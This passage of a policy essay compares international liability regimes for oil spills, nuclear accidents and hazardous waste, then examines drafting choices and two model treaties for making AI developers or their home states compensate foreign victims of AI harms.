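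The 1992 Fund pays most of what the owner and insurer do not, up to a total of about $270 million per spill. It pays when the damage exceeds the owner's liability cap, when the owner is exempt from liability, or when the owner and insurer cannot pay in full. It does not pay for damage caused by acts of war or by oil from warships, and the claimant must show that the oil came from a tanker. States can also join a third tier, the Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to about $1 billion.

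Oil importers finance the Fund. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year owes the Fund a levy on each tonne. The levies set for 2024 totalled about 4.2 pence per tonne, so a refinery that received 10 million tonnes would have owed about £421,000. Governments owe nothing unless they have volunteered to pay on the importers' behalf.

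The conventions' definition of damage settles two questions that the Space Liability Convention left open in Canada's claim over Cosmos 954. Victims can recover the cost of preventive measures even if no oil escapes, provided the threat was grave and imminent. Hotels as well as fishermen can also recover lost income. For damage to nature itself, the conventions cover only reasonable work to restore it, not the loss of animals such as seabirds.

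### What the oil funds have paid

Between October 1978 and the end of 2025, the funds dealt with more than 150 incidents and paid £823 million in compensation, according to the IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That total excludes what shipowners' insurers paid first. The Space Liability Convention, which dates from six years before the first oil fund began operating, has led to one claim and a payment of C$3 million.

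The comparison is a little unfair, because tankers spill oil far more often than satellites hit anything. The size of the individual claims is better evidence of why the design works. In June 2024 a collision in Singapore spilled oil from the tanker Marine Honour, and 137 fishers in the Malaysian state of Johor claimed a total of about $150,000, or about $1,100 each. No foreign ministry would open a dispute with Singapore over sums that small. The Fund sent fisheries experts to interview the fishers. After the Princess Empress sank in the Philippines in 2023, 36,873 claims, mostly from fishing communities, had led to a payment by the end of 2025.

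The system also pays when nobody can find the polluter. In February 2024 the barge Gulfstream capsized off Tobago and spilled an estimated 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached the Dutch island of Bonaire. The barge had no insurer, and investigators still don't know who owned it. Angola arrested the tug involved, but it escaped in November 2024. The Fund had paid out about $6.5 million by the end of 2025. Victims had to show what kind of vessel the oil came from, and the importers paid in place of the missing owner.

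A hospital claiming from an AI fund built this way would not have to identify the criminal who attacked it, but it would still have to show that an AI system caused the damage. That is harder than showing that fuel oil on a beach came from a tanker.

The Fund's director has warned about the growing "dark fleet" of unsafe or uninsured tankers, many of which carry sanctioned oil. When an uninsured tanker spills oil, importers elsewhere pay the owner's share of the compensation. At the end of 2025, 30 of the 123 member states had not filed all their reports of oil receipts, which makes it harder to bill their importers. If a state's reports or its importers' payments are two or more years behind, the Fund postpones paying the government's claims but not those of private victims. That rule currently applies to 16 states, including Russia, where two tankers spilled oil in December 2024.

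The two countries that matter most for AI are also largely outside the Fund. The United States attends its meetings as an observer and has relied on its own law and fund since 1990, the year after the Exxon Valdez spill in Alaska. China has joined the liability convention, but within China the fund convention applies only to Hong Kong.

It is much clearer that the oil system pays for spills than that it prevents them. Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s. Double hulls and port inspections probably explain more of that drop than liability does, because the levy charges importers the same per tonne whether they use safe or unsafe ships. Michigan's public fund for leaking fuel tanks also didn't charge more for higher risk, and leaks fell after the state closed it in the 1990s.

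### What the cap left unpaid after the Prestige

On 13 November 2002 the Prestige, a 26-year-old tanker registered in the Bahamas, began leaking heavy fuel oil off Galicia in north-western Spain. According to its insurer, the London P&I Club (2017), Spain refused it refuge and made it head out to sea, where it sank six days later. More than 63,000 tonnes escaped, and oil reached Spain, France and Portugal. The IOPC Funds' *Incidents involving the 1992 Fund* (2005) recorded claims of €829 million in Spain, €97 million in France and €4.3 million in Portugal by September 2005. The conventions made €171.5 million available.

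The final figures come from Spain's Supreme Court, which set the damages in December 2018, and from the IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025).

| | € million |
|---|---|
| Pollution damage awarded by the Spanish court | 885.0 |
| Purely environmental and moral damage awarded | 554.1 |
| Total awarded, before interest | 1,439.1 |
| Shipowner's cap, paid by the insurer | 22.8 |
| The Fund's share | 148.7 |
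| Total available under the conventions, for all three countries | 171.5 |

The Fund doesn't cover the €554.1 million. For pollution damage, the payment level was 15.22 per cent, so a claimant with a proven loss of €10,000 was due €1,522. At that rate, claimants would receive about €135 million of the €885 million awarded in Spain, leaving about €750 million unpaid.

Governments covered much of the gap. Spanish victims could claim from Spain's finance ministry instead of the Fund, according to Consorseguros. France agreed to be paid last for its own costs, which allowed the Fund to pay small French claimants 30 per cent.

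Spain tried hard to recover the remainder. In 2016 its Supreme Court held the captain criminally liable, removed the cap on the owner's liability, and held the insurer liable up to its $1 billion policy limit (Comité Maritime International's *The IOPCFunds* (2023)). Removing the cap did little by itself, because the owner had lost its ship.

The insurer did have money. But under the convention an insurer can rely on the cap even when the owner has lost the right to it, and the London P&I Club had already deposited the capped sum with the court. For anything more, Spain had to rely on the insurance policy, which sent disputes to arbitration in London and obliged the Club to pay only after the owner had paid the victims in full out of its own money, which a ruined shipowner could not do.

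In March 2019 the Spanish courts ordered the Club to pay about €855 million, and Spain asked the English courts to enforce the order. A 2022 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union helped Spain, but England's Court of Appeal refused enforcement in *Kingdom of Spain v. The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance Association Limited* (2024) because an arbitrator had decided in 2013 that Spain was bound by the policy's terms. The Court of Appeal also rejected the Club's claim for compensation from Spain and France for suing it in the wrong place.

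On 28 October 2026, 24 years after the spill, the UK Supreme Court overturned that part of the ruling and backed the Club's attempt to seek damages from both countries, as Law360's *Top UK Court Revives Insurer's Damages Bid In Oil Spill Dispute* reported. Spain, the main victim, can no longer collect the €855 million and may owe the polluter's insurer compensation, in an amount still to be settled, according to González (2026), in *Varapalo definitivo por el Prestige*.

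Attempts to recover from the American Bureau of Shipping, which had inspected and classed the ship, have been no more successful. An American appeals court rejected Spain's claim in 2012 for lack of evidence that the company had been reckless. France and the Fund sued in Bordeaux, where a court ruled in February 2025 that they had sued too late. Both have appealed.

So the treaty money was paid with little dispute about who owed it, and the litigation was almost entirely about the money above the cap. The cap at the time of the Prestige spill was 135 million Special Drawing Rights, an accounting unit based on several currencies. Governments have since raised it to 203 million, and to 750 million for members of the Supplementary Fund, including Spain, France and Portugal. At the exchange rate used for the Prestige, 750 million would be about €953 million, which is more than the pollution damage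 the Spanish court awarded. No spill has been large enough to need the Supplementary Fund.

### Nuclear power

The nuclear conventions are slightly older than the oil ones and work in much the same way. Western European states adopted the Paris Convention in 1960, and the Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to the whole world. Both make the operator of a nuclear plant liable without proof of fault and require it to hold insurance or other security. Victims cannot sue anyone else, including the company that designed or built the reactor. American manufacturers had pressed for this protection in the 1950s, because a single accident abroad could have bankrupted them.

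India tried a different rule in 2010, when its parliament, with Bhopal in mind, gave nuclear operators a right to recover compensation from suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor companies mostly stayed out of the Indian market, and India repealed the law in December 2025.

Victims of a nuclear accident normally have to sue in the country where the accident happened, whereas victims of an oil spill sue where the damage happened. If a French reactor contaminated a German farmer's crops, the farmer would have to sue in France. One advantage of a single court is that it can divide limited money fairly among all the victims. Under the oil conventions, a spill that reaches three countries can lead to three sets of lawsuits, as the Prestige spill did.

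Governments add to the compensation that the operator pays. Under the revised Paris Convention and its supplementary treaty, in force since January 2022, the operator must be liable for at least €700 million. The state where the plant is located then covers damage up to a total of €1.2 billion, and all the members together cover damage up to €1.5 billion. A separate convention, which took effect in 2015, has a similar structure. Its members, which include the United States, Japan, India and Canada, contribute to a joint fund mainly according to their nuclear capacity.

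Membership of the nuclear liability treaties is patchy. France, Germany and Britain belong to the Paris system, and Russia and Ukraine to the Vienna one. China and South Korea, which have more than 80 reactors between them, have joined none of the treaties. Austria and Ireland, which have no nuclear plants, have stayed out because they would have had to accept limited compensation and a foreign court. A 1999 Austrian law lets victims sue in Austria with no cap on compensation, but a judgment there might be hard to enforce in the country where the reactor is.

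### How claims after Fukushima were paid

Japan belonged to none of these conventions when an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. Its own law was similar but did not cap the operator's liability. It required the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), to hold ¥120 billion of cover for the site. By December 2023 the government was estimating compensation at ¥9.2 trillion, more than $60 billion at the time and about 77 times the cover.

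The law exempted operators from liability for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government decided that the exemption did not apply. TEPCO could not have paid the claims without help, so in September 2011 the state set up a corporation to finance them with government bonds. TEPCO and the other nuclear utilities repay this money over decades, partly through electricity bills. In 2012 the state took control of TEPCO by buying a majority of its voting shares.

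A government committee published guidelines with standard sums, such as ¥100,000 a month for the distress of most evacuees. People applied to TEPCO directly, and those who disagreed with its offer could use a free mediation service or go to court. This system worked far better than any interstate claim has at paying large numbers of people. It is less encouraging as a test of liability, because TEPCO's unlimited liability meant in practice that the state lent it the money and other utilities' customers helped to pay it back.

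Foreign victims did badly. Sailors from an American aircraft carrier that had brought aid to Japan filed suit in California against TEPCO and General Electric, which had designed some of the reactors. The courts dismissed the case, with the final appeal ruling in 2020. They left the claims against TEPCO to Japanese courts and rejected those against General Electric because Japanese law makes only the operator liable. In 2016, a Tokyo court had rejected a suit by several thousand people against the reactor manufacturers for the same reason.

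No government claimed compensation from Japan. China and South Korea restricted imports of Japanese seafood instead, much as governments blocked Grok rather than claim against the United States. Japan brought an interstate case against the South Korean restrictions at the World Trade Organization and lost on appeal in 2019.

### Treaties that states did not join

Governments have tried to repeat the oil design for other dangers, mostly without success. The table gives the position in late 2026.

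| Treaty | Adopted | Needed to take effect | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lugano Convention, on activities dangerous to the environment | 1993 | 3 ratifications | 9 signatures, no ratifications |
| Basel Protocol, on hazardous waste | 1999 | 20 ratifications | Not in force, with around a dozen |
| Kyiv Protocol, on industrial accidents affecting shared rivers and lakes | 2003 | 16 ratifications | Not in force, with 1 |
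| Liability annex to the Antarctic environmental protocol | 2005 | Approval by all 28 states then governing Antarctica | Not in force; most have approved |
| Convention on hazardous cargo by sea | 1996, revised 2010 | 12 states, with conditions on shipping and cargo | In force from 29 November 2027 |
| Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 2010 | 40 ratifications | In force since 2018, with more than 50 |

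The Basel Protocol would make waste exporters strictly liable until the company disposing of the waste takes it over. It was still not in force in July 2025, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation*. Verdragenbank's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* and ECOLEX's *Basel Protocol on Liability and Compensation* show that Botswana, Colombia, Ethiopia, Ghana and Liberia have committed themselves to it. Britain, Denmark, Finland and France signed it in December 2000 but never ratified it.

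In 2006, a local contractor dumped toxic waste from the ship Probo Koala around Abidjan in Côte d'Ivoire, the kind of disaster the Basel Protocol covers. The oil trader Trafigura had chartered the ship. Without admitting liability, it paid the Ivorian government about $200 million, and in 2009 it paid £30 million, about £1,000 each, to settle with some 30,000 people who had sued it in London. The claimants had no treaty to rely on, but English courts could hear the case because Trafigura had a company in Britain.

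Only Hungary has ratified the Kyiv Protocol. In January 2000, cyanide from a Romanian gold mine had poisoned the Tisza, which flows through Hungary. Romania has not ratified the protocol, under which compensation would mostly go from upstream countries to downstream ones.

The convention on hazardous cargo by sea covers chemicals, liquefied gas and similar goods. It copies the oil system, with an insured shipowner paying first and a fund financed by cargo receivers paying next, up to about $360 million per incident, according to PortCalls' *UN maritime treaty on hazardous cargo liability takes effect Nov 2027*. It will take effect in November 2027, 31 years after governments first adopted it. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, confirmed the date in June 2026 in *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026). Thirteen states had joined by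 the end of that month, according to the HNS Convention (2026) website.

Part of that delay arose because every government gained by waiting for others to join, as a fund with few member countries must charge each country's importers more. In early 2026 the eight members received only about 22 million tonnes of the relevant cargo a year, and the convention required 40 million. According to the IOPC Funds, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden had planned for years to join at the same time to share the cost more fairly. The treaty passed its threshold in May 2026. Governments also had trouble establishing how much each company received of thousands of different substances. Oil does not pose this problem because it arrives in large quantities at a few terminals.

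The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol succeeded by requiring less of its members. Each member must have a public authority that can order a company to repair damage to biodiversity from genetically modified organisms, or repair it and bill the company. The protocol leaves lawsuits by victims to national law. Countries could therefore join without changing their courts or setting up a fund, but foreign victims gain little from it.

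### Why oil succeeded where others failed

*Beyond the Liability Wall* (Sachs 2008) identifies three obstacles to explain why governments had negotiated more than a dozen civil liability treaties but brought few into force. Rich and poor countries wanted different things. Negotiations were expensive, and each government expected little benefit from them. The treaties also contained terms too onerous for governments to accept.

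His first obstacle closely fits the Basel Protocol, because the countries that expected to receive waste ratified it and the exporters did not. The second fits the Antarctic annex, since few emergencies there are likely to cost anyone much. The third fits the Lugano Convention, which set no cap on liability and covered a very wide range of dangerous activities.

All three should have applied to oil as well. Governments disagreed sharply in 1969. Shipping countries wanted to protect their shipowners, coastal countries wanted full compensation, and Canada thought the convention so weak that it stayed out until 1989. But the dispute wasn't between rich and poor countries, and governments could settle it at almost no cost to themselves by having shipowners pay the first part of the compensation and oil importers the second.

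The levy also kept poor countries in the Fund. In 2024, 38 member territories received no contributing oil, among them Sierra Leone and the Gambia, so their companies owed nothing while their fishermen were fully covered. Switzerland and Luxembourg belong to the Fund for the same reason, even though neither has a coast. India now receives the most contributing oil, 17 per cent of the total, and its importers pay accordingly. Under the Basel Protocol, rich exporters would have paid to protect people in poor countries, whereas the countries that import the most oil also have many of the coasts at risk.

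The benefits of the oil treaty were also easier to see. Every coastal state could imagine a spill like the Torrey Canyon's on its own beaches, and spills have been frequent enough for the Fund to handle claims regularly. The terms were mild, at least for shipowners. Oil therefore does not refute Sachs's argument, because all three of his obstacles were weak in this case. The remaining question is why they were weak.

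One reason some of these treaties succeeded is that a small, well-organised industry wanted them. After the Torrey Canyon oil spill, tanker owners and oil companies feared that each country would write its own law, perhaps with unlimited liability. They set up voluntary compensation schemes in 1969 and 1971, before either oil convention took effect. A treaty gave them one set of rules, one certificate for every port and a cap on liability. Nuclear suppliers wanted a treaty for similar reasons. No comparable group of waste exporters lobbied for the Basel Protocol, and exporters that faced little risk of being sued had nothing to gain from it.

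Two other explanations are that oil spills are frequent and visible, and that the source of the oil is easy to identify. The next table is a rough test of all three explanations. Its entries on industry and accidents are judgments, not measurements.

| Field | Few companies bear most of the cost | Frequent accidents | Source easy to identify | Years from adoption to taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
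| Oil from tankers, 1969 | Yes | Yes | Usually | 6 |
| Nuclear power, Paris Convention | Yes | No | Yes | 8 |
| Hazardous cargo by sea | No | Some | Usually | 31 |
| Industrial accidents on rivers | No | Some | Usually | Not after 23 |
| Hazardous waste | No | Yes, but often hidden | Often not | Not after 27 |

Frequent accidents aren't necessary for a treaty to take effect quickly, because the nuclear conventions did so without them. An easily identified source isn't enough, because the Kyiv Protocol failed even though everyone knew where the cyanide in the Tisza came from. Of these factors, only a concentrated industry separates the two quick treaties from the rest. But five cases are too few to prove much, and these five differ in many other ways. In the 1960s, for example, governments were subsidising nuclear power and wanted a treaty for their own reasons.

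How often accidents happen does help explain how much states and victims use a treaty once they have it. The oil funds regularly receive new claims. Hardly anyone has claimed under the Paris and Vienna nuclear conventions, although both took effect before the oil funds opened in 1978.

The AI industry resembles oil and nuclear power in that a handful of companies build the most capable models, but those companies do not yet face the same pressure to accept liability. Tanker owners accepted strict liability in exchange for a cap because they thought the alternative was unlimited claims in dozens of countries. American reactor makers had the same fear about accidents in Europe. An AI developer that expects to pay for 1 per cent of the harm it causes abroad, as in the earlier example, has little reason to make that bargain. That could change if national courts began awarding large sums against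 developers, or if a few large markets required insurance as a condition of entry.

The American experience with oil suggests that a country with a large enough market can make foreign companies pay without a treaty. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress set its own, higher liability limits instead of joining the revised conventions, and it let individual states impose unlimited liability. Shipowners objected, and some threatened to stop calling at American ports, but tankers kept coming because the market was too large to give up.

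## Choices in drafting an AI liability treaty

No government appears to have formally proposed a treaty that would make states or developers pay for the harm an AI system does abroad. Governments have proposed treaties on AI safety, and advisory bodies and academics have written about compensation, but nobody has yet drafted a treaty that covers both.

### What governments and researchers have proposed

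On 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. A framework convention usually states principles and leaves harder obligations to later protocols, so governments could add liability afterwards. They took this approach with hazardous waste, but the Basel Protocol on liability came ten years after the main convention and has still not taken effect.

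The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. In November he urged governments to put safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The United States is the main obstacle. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

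The AI treaties that researchers have drafted aim to prevent harm. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals of this kind and finds that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. It also proposes a treaty that would add audits and let a network of national safety institutes halt development. The review has no heading on compensation.

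One binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 9 requires parties to ensure "accountability and responsibility" for AI's adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, to the extent that a party's existing international obligations demand them. The convention excludes national defence, does not require parties to apply it to national security, and gives no state a right to compensation from another.

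An earlier text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft* (2022), would have required a continuous chain of "legal liability for any unlawful harm". The final Article 9 omits those words, and the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) mentions civil liability only as one of several ways to comply. States have been slow to join even this milder treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan, but only the European Union has ratified, and the treaty needs five ratifications to take effect.

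The clearest call for work on liability itself came from a volunteer group at the UN's Internet Governance Forum. Levy, Pajaro Velasquez and colleagues (2024) asked for a Global AI Liability Task Force to develop harmonised principles and explore an international framework, arguing that companies would otherwise seek out the country with the most lenient rules. The group's October draft, the Internet Governance Forum's *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024), had asked only for the principles, so the international framework was a late addition. A more official project may produce harmonised principles first. UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute in Rome that drafts model laws and conventions on private law, has put civil liability for digital risks on its programme for 2026 to 2028 (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026).

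Tran comes closest to describing a global system. It would be modelled on the layered compensation for nuclear accidents and have four parts: strict liability, channelling of claims to one accountable party, collective compensation funds, and risk-sharing between states. Tran deliberately proposes no specific design, because rivalry between the United States and China makes agreement unlikely, so a drafter would still have to decide how each part works.

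### Who pays, and for which harms

A treaty could make the developer's home state pay, the developer pay, or both pay in turn. A state cannot go bankrupt or move abroad, and a government that expects to pay has a reason to regulate. But the state may recover very little from the company, as nations that launch spacecraft do, and then the developer's incentives would hardly change. National laws that set low caps on what the state can recover would be a sign of this problem. Developer liability puts the cost on the company that decides how much to test, but only up to the value of its assets. It would be failing if developers began releasing their riskiest models through subsidiaries with little money. Making the company pay first, with a fund or a state covering the rest, has worked best for oil spills. If the fund or state had to pay for most accidents, the company's share would be too low.

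The treaty must also specify which company is liable. Tran points out that nuclear liability falls on large plant operators, whereas the company deploying an AI system may be a start-up in a poor country. Channelling claims to the company that trained the model avoids relying on the start-up for compensation, but it makes the developer liable for uses it neither chose nor saw.

The narrowest trigger for liability is the definition of damage in the 1972 Space Liability Convention. Insurers can price what it covers and courts know how to value it, but it leaves out lost income and possibly corrupted data. A definition that included both would cover most victims but would also deter governments, as the Lugano Convention did.

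A third option is a threshold, such as the $1 billion of property damage in the Future of Life Institute's model bill. This would keep everyday disputes out of the treaty, but a country that lost $990 million would recover nothing, while one that lost $1.01 billion could recover everything. A deductible is better. If the treaty paid only for losses above the first $100 million, it would treat the two countries almost alike, and neither would gain much from arguing over a few million dollars of damage.

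Under a narrow definition of harm, nobody could claim for many of the harms that governments record. A broad definition would drive away insurers and member states, and a threshold would lead some claimants to inflate their losses to reach it. Every major power would probably refuse to join a treaty that covered military use, but a treaty that excluded it would not have applied to the NotPetya cyberattack.

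### Who may claim, and where

If only governments may claim, there will be few claims, and Mexico's handling of SpaceX debris illustrates why. The oil conventions let fishermen, hotels and governments all claim for their own losses, which seems right for AI too. The drawback is that somebody has to process tens of thousands of small claims. A register of incidents would show whether the choice had worked. If it listed forty serious incidents and nobody had claimed under the treaty, then either the treaty gave the right to claim to the wrong parties or its procedure was too hard.

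A treaty could assign claims to the developer's national courts, the victims' national courts, or an international tribunal. The developer's courts have power over its money and records, but they are far from the victims and may decline to hear the case. In 1986 an American judge dismissed the Bhopal victims' lawsuit against Union Carbide on the ground that it should be heard in India. The victims' own courts are more convenient for them, but the developer may have no assets there to seize.

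The best precedent for a tribunal is the one the United States and Iran set up in 1981. American claimants with more than $250,000 at stake could bring their own cases, the awards were binding, and the money came from a $1 billion account of previously frozen Iranian assets, which Iran had to top up. Americans collected more than $2 billion even though the two governments had no diplomatic relations, probably more because the money was set aside beforehand than because of goodwill.

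An AI treaty could copy this and also declare the tribunal's decisions to be arbitral awards, which courts in more than 170 countries enforce under the New York Convention of 1958. The United States and China enforce only awards in commercial disputes, so the text should say that claims under the treaty count as commercial, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did for investors' claims. If awards stayed unpaid after a year, or governments left after losing, as Colombia did in 2012, that would show the forum was not working.

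### Who keeps the logs

Proof of an AI harm depends mostly on the developer's records, so the treaty should require developers to keep them. Hosting companies may see little more than encrypted traffic. If a regulator held copies, a government would have an archive of users' conversations with AI systems.

Privacy is the strongest objection to long retention. One compromise is to keep full logs for, say, 90 days and a hash of each command for several years. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it is always the same for the same text. A hospital that had captured a malicious command could compute its hash and ask whether the developer's records contained a match. But an attacker could defeat this check by altering the command slightly before using it, because changing even one character changes the hash.

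The treaty also needs a penalty, which the Space Liability Convention lacks, for failing to produce evidence. The simplest would be for the tribunal to presume that a developer's system did what the claimant alleges if the developer cannot produce the logs it was required to keep. This would give developers a reason to keep good records, since the logs could disprove a false claim.

Developers might stop reporting incidents voluntarily. Aviation deals with this risk by separating safety investigations from decisions about blame. American law, for example, keeps the accident investigators' conclusions out of damages lawsuits. An AI treaty could protect voluntary reports in the same way and still let the tribunal demand the raw logs. The rules could be judged by how often a request for logs arrived after the developer had deleted them, and by how many voluntary reports developers published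 each year.

### Caps, insurance and a common fund

Compulsory insurance up to a liability cap guarantees some money for compensation, and the cap makes the insurance possible to buy. A treaty could instead require insurance for a minimum amount and leave liability above it unlimited. That would be appropriate for the largest developers, because they have assets worth pursuing.

A tanker's liability cap depends on its tonnage, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the computation used in training. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed proposals whose thresholds ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. They also note that better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation, so any figure would need regular revision. The cap could instead depend on revenue, which is easier to audit, but a developer earns no revenue from a dangerous model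 it gives away.

Whatever measure the treaty uses to set its liability cap, it needs a quick way to change the cap. The oil conventions let a two-thirds majority raise the limits without new ratifications, and governments used this procedure to increase the tanker cap by half after 2000. An AI cap without such a clause could be out of date before the treaty took effect.

Tran worries that high compulsory cover would shut out developers in countries with small insurance markets. Exempting smaller models would partly address this. The more likely problem is that insurers would refuse to offer cover, or would charge careful and careless developers the same premium. If premiums were the same, the treaty would compensate victims but do nothing to improve safety, like Michigan's public fund for leaking fuel tanks.

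A fund financed by a levy could pay above the cap, and also when nobody can identify the model that caused the harm. A recent scheme for injuries from Covid-19 vaccines in 92 poorer countries was financed by a charge of ten US cents a dose and did not require claimants to prove fault. For a death it paid twelve times the country's GDP per head, a predictable sum but a very small one in the poorest countries. Tran doubts that governments should finance anything similar for AI, because vaccination is a public good and AI development is mostly a private business. Taxpayers would bear the losses while companies kept the profits. A levy on developers avoids that objection.

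A levy would be difficult because there are so few AI companies to share it. After a serious nuclear accident in the United States, operators would owe more than $150 million for each of about 95 reactors. Together with the insurance held by the operator responsible for the accident, this would raise about $16 billion. To raise as much, five AI developers would owe $3.2 billion each. They would in effect be insuring their closest rivals, which would at least give them a strong interest in one another's safety. Unpaid contributions would be the first sign of trouble, as they are for the oil funds.

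### Which states have to join

A treaty that took effect after any ten ratifications might cover ten countries with no AI developers, much as the Basel Protocol attracted the countries that expected to receive waste. The treaty could instead take effect only once its members held a minimum share of the AI industry. This would ensure that it covered some developers, but it would also let the United States block the treaty by refusing to ratify, as it would do given its current politics.

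Drafters could get round the veto by borrowing a rule from the oil conventions, which require even ships from non-member states to carry an insurance certificate to use a member's port. If members similarly barred large developers from selling to their residents without a certificate of insurance, American and Chinese companies would have to comply to sell there. The treaty would then need large markets more than the developers' home states, so its entry into force should depend on the members' share of AI revenue. The European Union, Japan, India, Brazil and Britain might be enough. The treaty would have failed to attract the members it needs if they included neither a developer's home state nor a market that developers would be unwilling to lose.

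The rule would not apply to a developer that sells nothing in the member states, or to anyone who downloads a model and runs it at home.

### What governments can do without a new treaty

The European Union has gone furthest, with a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. If a company refuses to disclose evidence that a court has ordered, the court presumes the product was defective. When the manufacturer is outside the Union, the victim can sue its importer or representative in the Union. If a defect and a criminal's act together cause the harm, the manufacturer is still liable for the full amount, which matters a great deal for misuse of AI.

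Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital, a power company or a government cannot recover its own losses. The directive does not cover lost business, property used only for work, or free software supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not require insurance. Courts have yet to decide what level of safety the public is entitled to expect from a general-purpose model.

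A second directive, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with harm outside product law. The European Commission's 2022 proposal kept fault liability but made claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems, and would have presumed that a breach of a duty of care caused what the system did unless the defendant showed otherwise (Future of Life Institute, 2023). In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. If 27 governments with a common court and parliament could not agree on easing proof, agreement on a worldwide treaty will be harder to reach.

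A small country can act alone, as Singapore did with its Transboundary Haze Pollution Act of 2014. The Act applies to companies anywhere whose fires send smoke into Singapore. Fines run up to S$100,000 a day and S$2 million in total, and people harmed in Singapore can sue. If satellite and weather data point to a particular fire, the law presumes that the smoke came from it and that whoever owns or occupies the land was responsible. These presumptions address the difficulty of proving causation, which defeated most of the American claim over the Trail smelter.

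No company appears to have paid a fine or damages under the Act. After severe haze in 2015, Singapore's environment agency sent notices to six Indonesian companies and obtained a warrant against a director who had missed an interview, but Indonesia objected. Singapore's largest supermarket chain and other shops acted faster and stopped selling products from Asia Pulp & Paper, one of the firms under scrutiny. An AI law on this pattern would work against developers with local customers but hardly at all against others.

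Suing the foreign state itself is a poor option. In April 2020 Missouri sued China in an American federal court over the Covid-19 pandemic. An appeals court threw out everything except a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment, which the judges treated as commercial conduct and therefore outside China's immunity. China never appeared, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion by default. Missouri does not appear to have collected any of it. American law usually lets a creditor seize a foreign government's property only if it is commercial and connected with the claim. In December 2025 Missouri's attorney general disclosed that the city of Wuhan and two Chinese research bodies had sued Missouri in a Chinese court for about $50 billion.

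A developer has no such immunity, so a judgment against one is easier to collect, provided the developer has assets that a court can seize. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay billions of dollars for oil pollution in the Amazon. Chevron had no assets in Ecuador, and in 2014 an American judge found that the plaintiffs' lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud and barred them from enforcing it in the United States. Courts in Canada, Brazil and Argentina also refused to enforce it, and the villagers who sued have received nothing from it.

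Two governments can also agree on compensation before any harm occurs. When the United States let Canada build the Gut Dam in the early 1900s, it required Canada to compensate American property owners for damage. This gave the owners a legal basis for their claims that other victims lacked, but the condition did not specify a tribunal to settle the amount. Russia, which rents the Baikonur launch site from Kazakhstan, has paid for damage from crashed rockets, though after a 2007 crash it paid much less than Kazakhstan asked for.

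The natural time for a government to negotiate liability terms with an AI developer is when the developer wants something from it, such as land and electricity for a data centre or a contract to run public services. In return, the government could ask for insurance, access to logs and arbitration. Such an agreement requires only two parties to sign and no general theory of liability, but countries that developers don't need will get poor terms or none.

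### Two model treaties

The first model copies the 1972 Convention as closely as AI allows.

1. Damage means death, injury, other impairment of health, or loss of or damage to property.
2. A home state is one in which a developer has its headquarters, or trained or released the system.
3. A home state is absolutely liable for damage that the system causes in another member state. If there are several home states, the claimant may demand the whole sum from any of them.
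4. Only a state may claim, through diplomatic channels, within a year of the damage or of identifying the home state.
5. If the states have not settled within a year, a three-member claims commission decides. Its decision binds them only if both have agreed to that.
6. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications.

The second model makes insured developers liable.

1. A developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is strictly liable for damage the model causes in a member state, except in war. Damage includes lost income, corrupted data and reasonable preventive costs.
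2. Individuals, companies and governments may claim directly from the developer or its insurer.
3. Liability stops at $5 billion per incident unless the developer was reckless. The developer must insure up to that sum.
4. Members allow no covered model on their markets without a certificate of insurance, wherever the developer is based.
5. Developers keep logs for the period the treaty sets. If required logs are missing, the tribunal presumes causation.
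6. A fund, financed by a levy on the developers' revenue in member states, pays losses between $5 billion and $20 billion.
7. A standing tribunal issues binding awards, which members enforce as commercial arbitral awards. A two-thirds majority may change any figure in the treaty.
8. The treaty takes effect when its members account for 40 per cent of the covered developers' revenue.

The first treaty would most likely fail after an accident, when a foreign ministry decides whether to claim compensation. Governments might well sign it because Article 5 means that no member can be forced to pay a particular sum, but that also makes a claim hardly worth a dispute with another government. A ministry that did claim would probably settle for part of a total that already left out most of the loss.

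The second treaty would most likely fail before it took effect. Developers would lobby against it, the American government would treat it as a trade barrier, and the government of each market would be tempted to let the others join first. If it did take effect, it would be weakest when a criminal ran a published model on a private computer, because there would be no logs.

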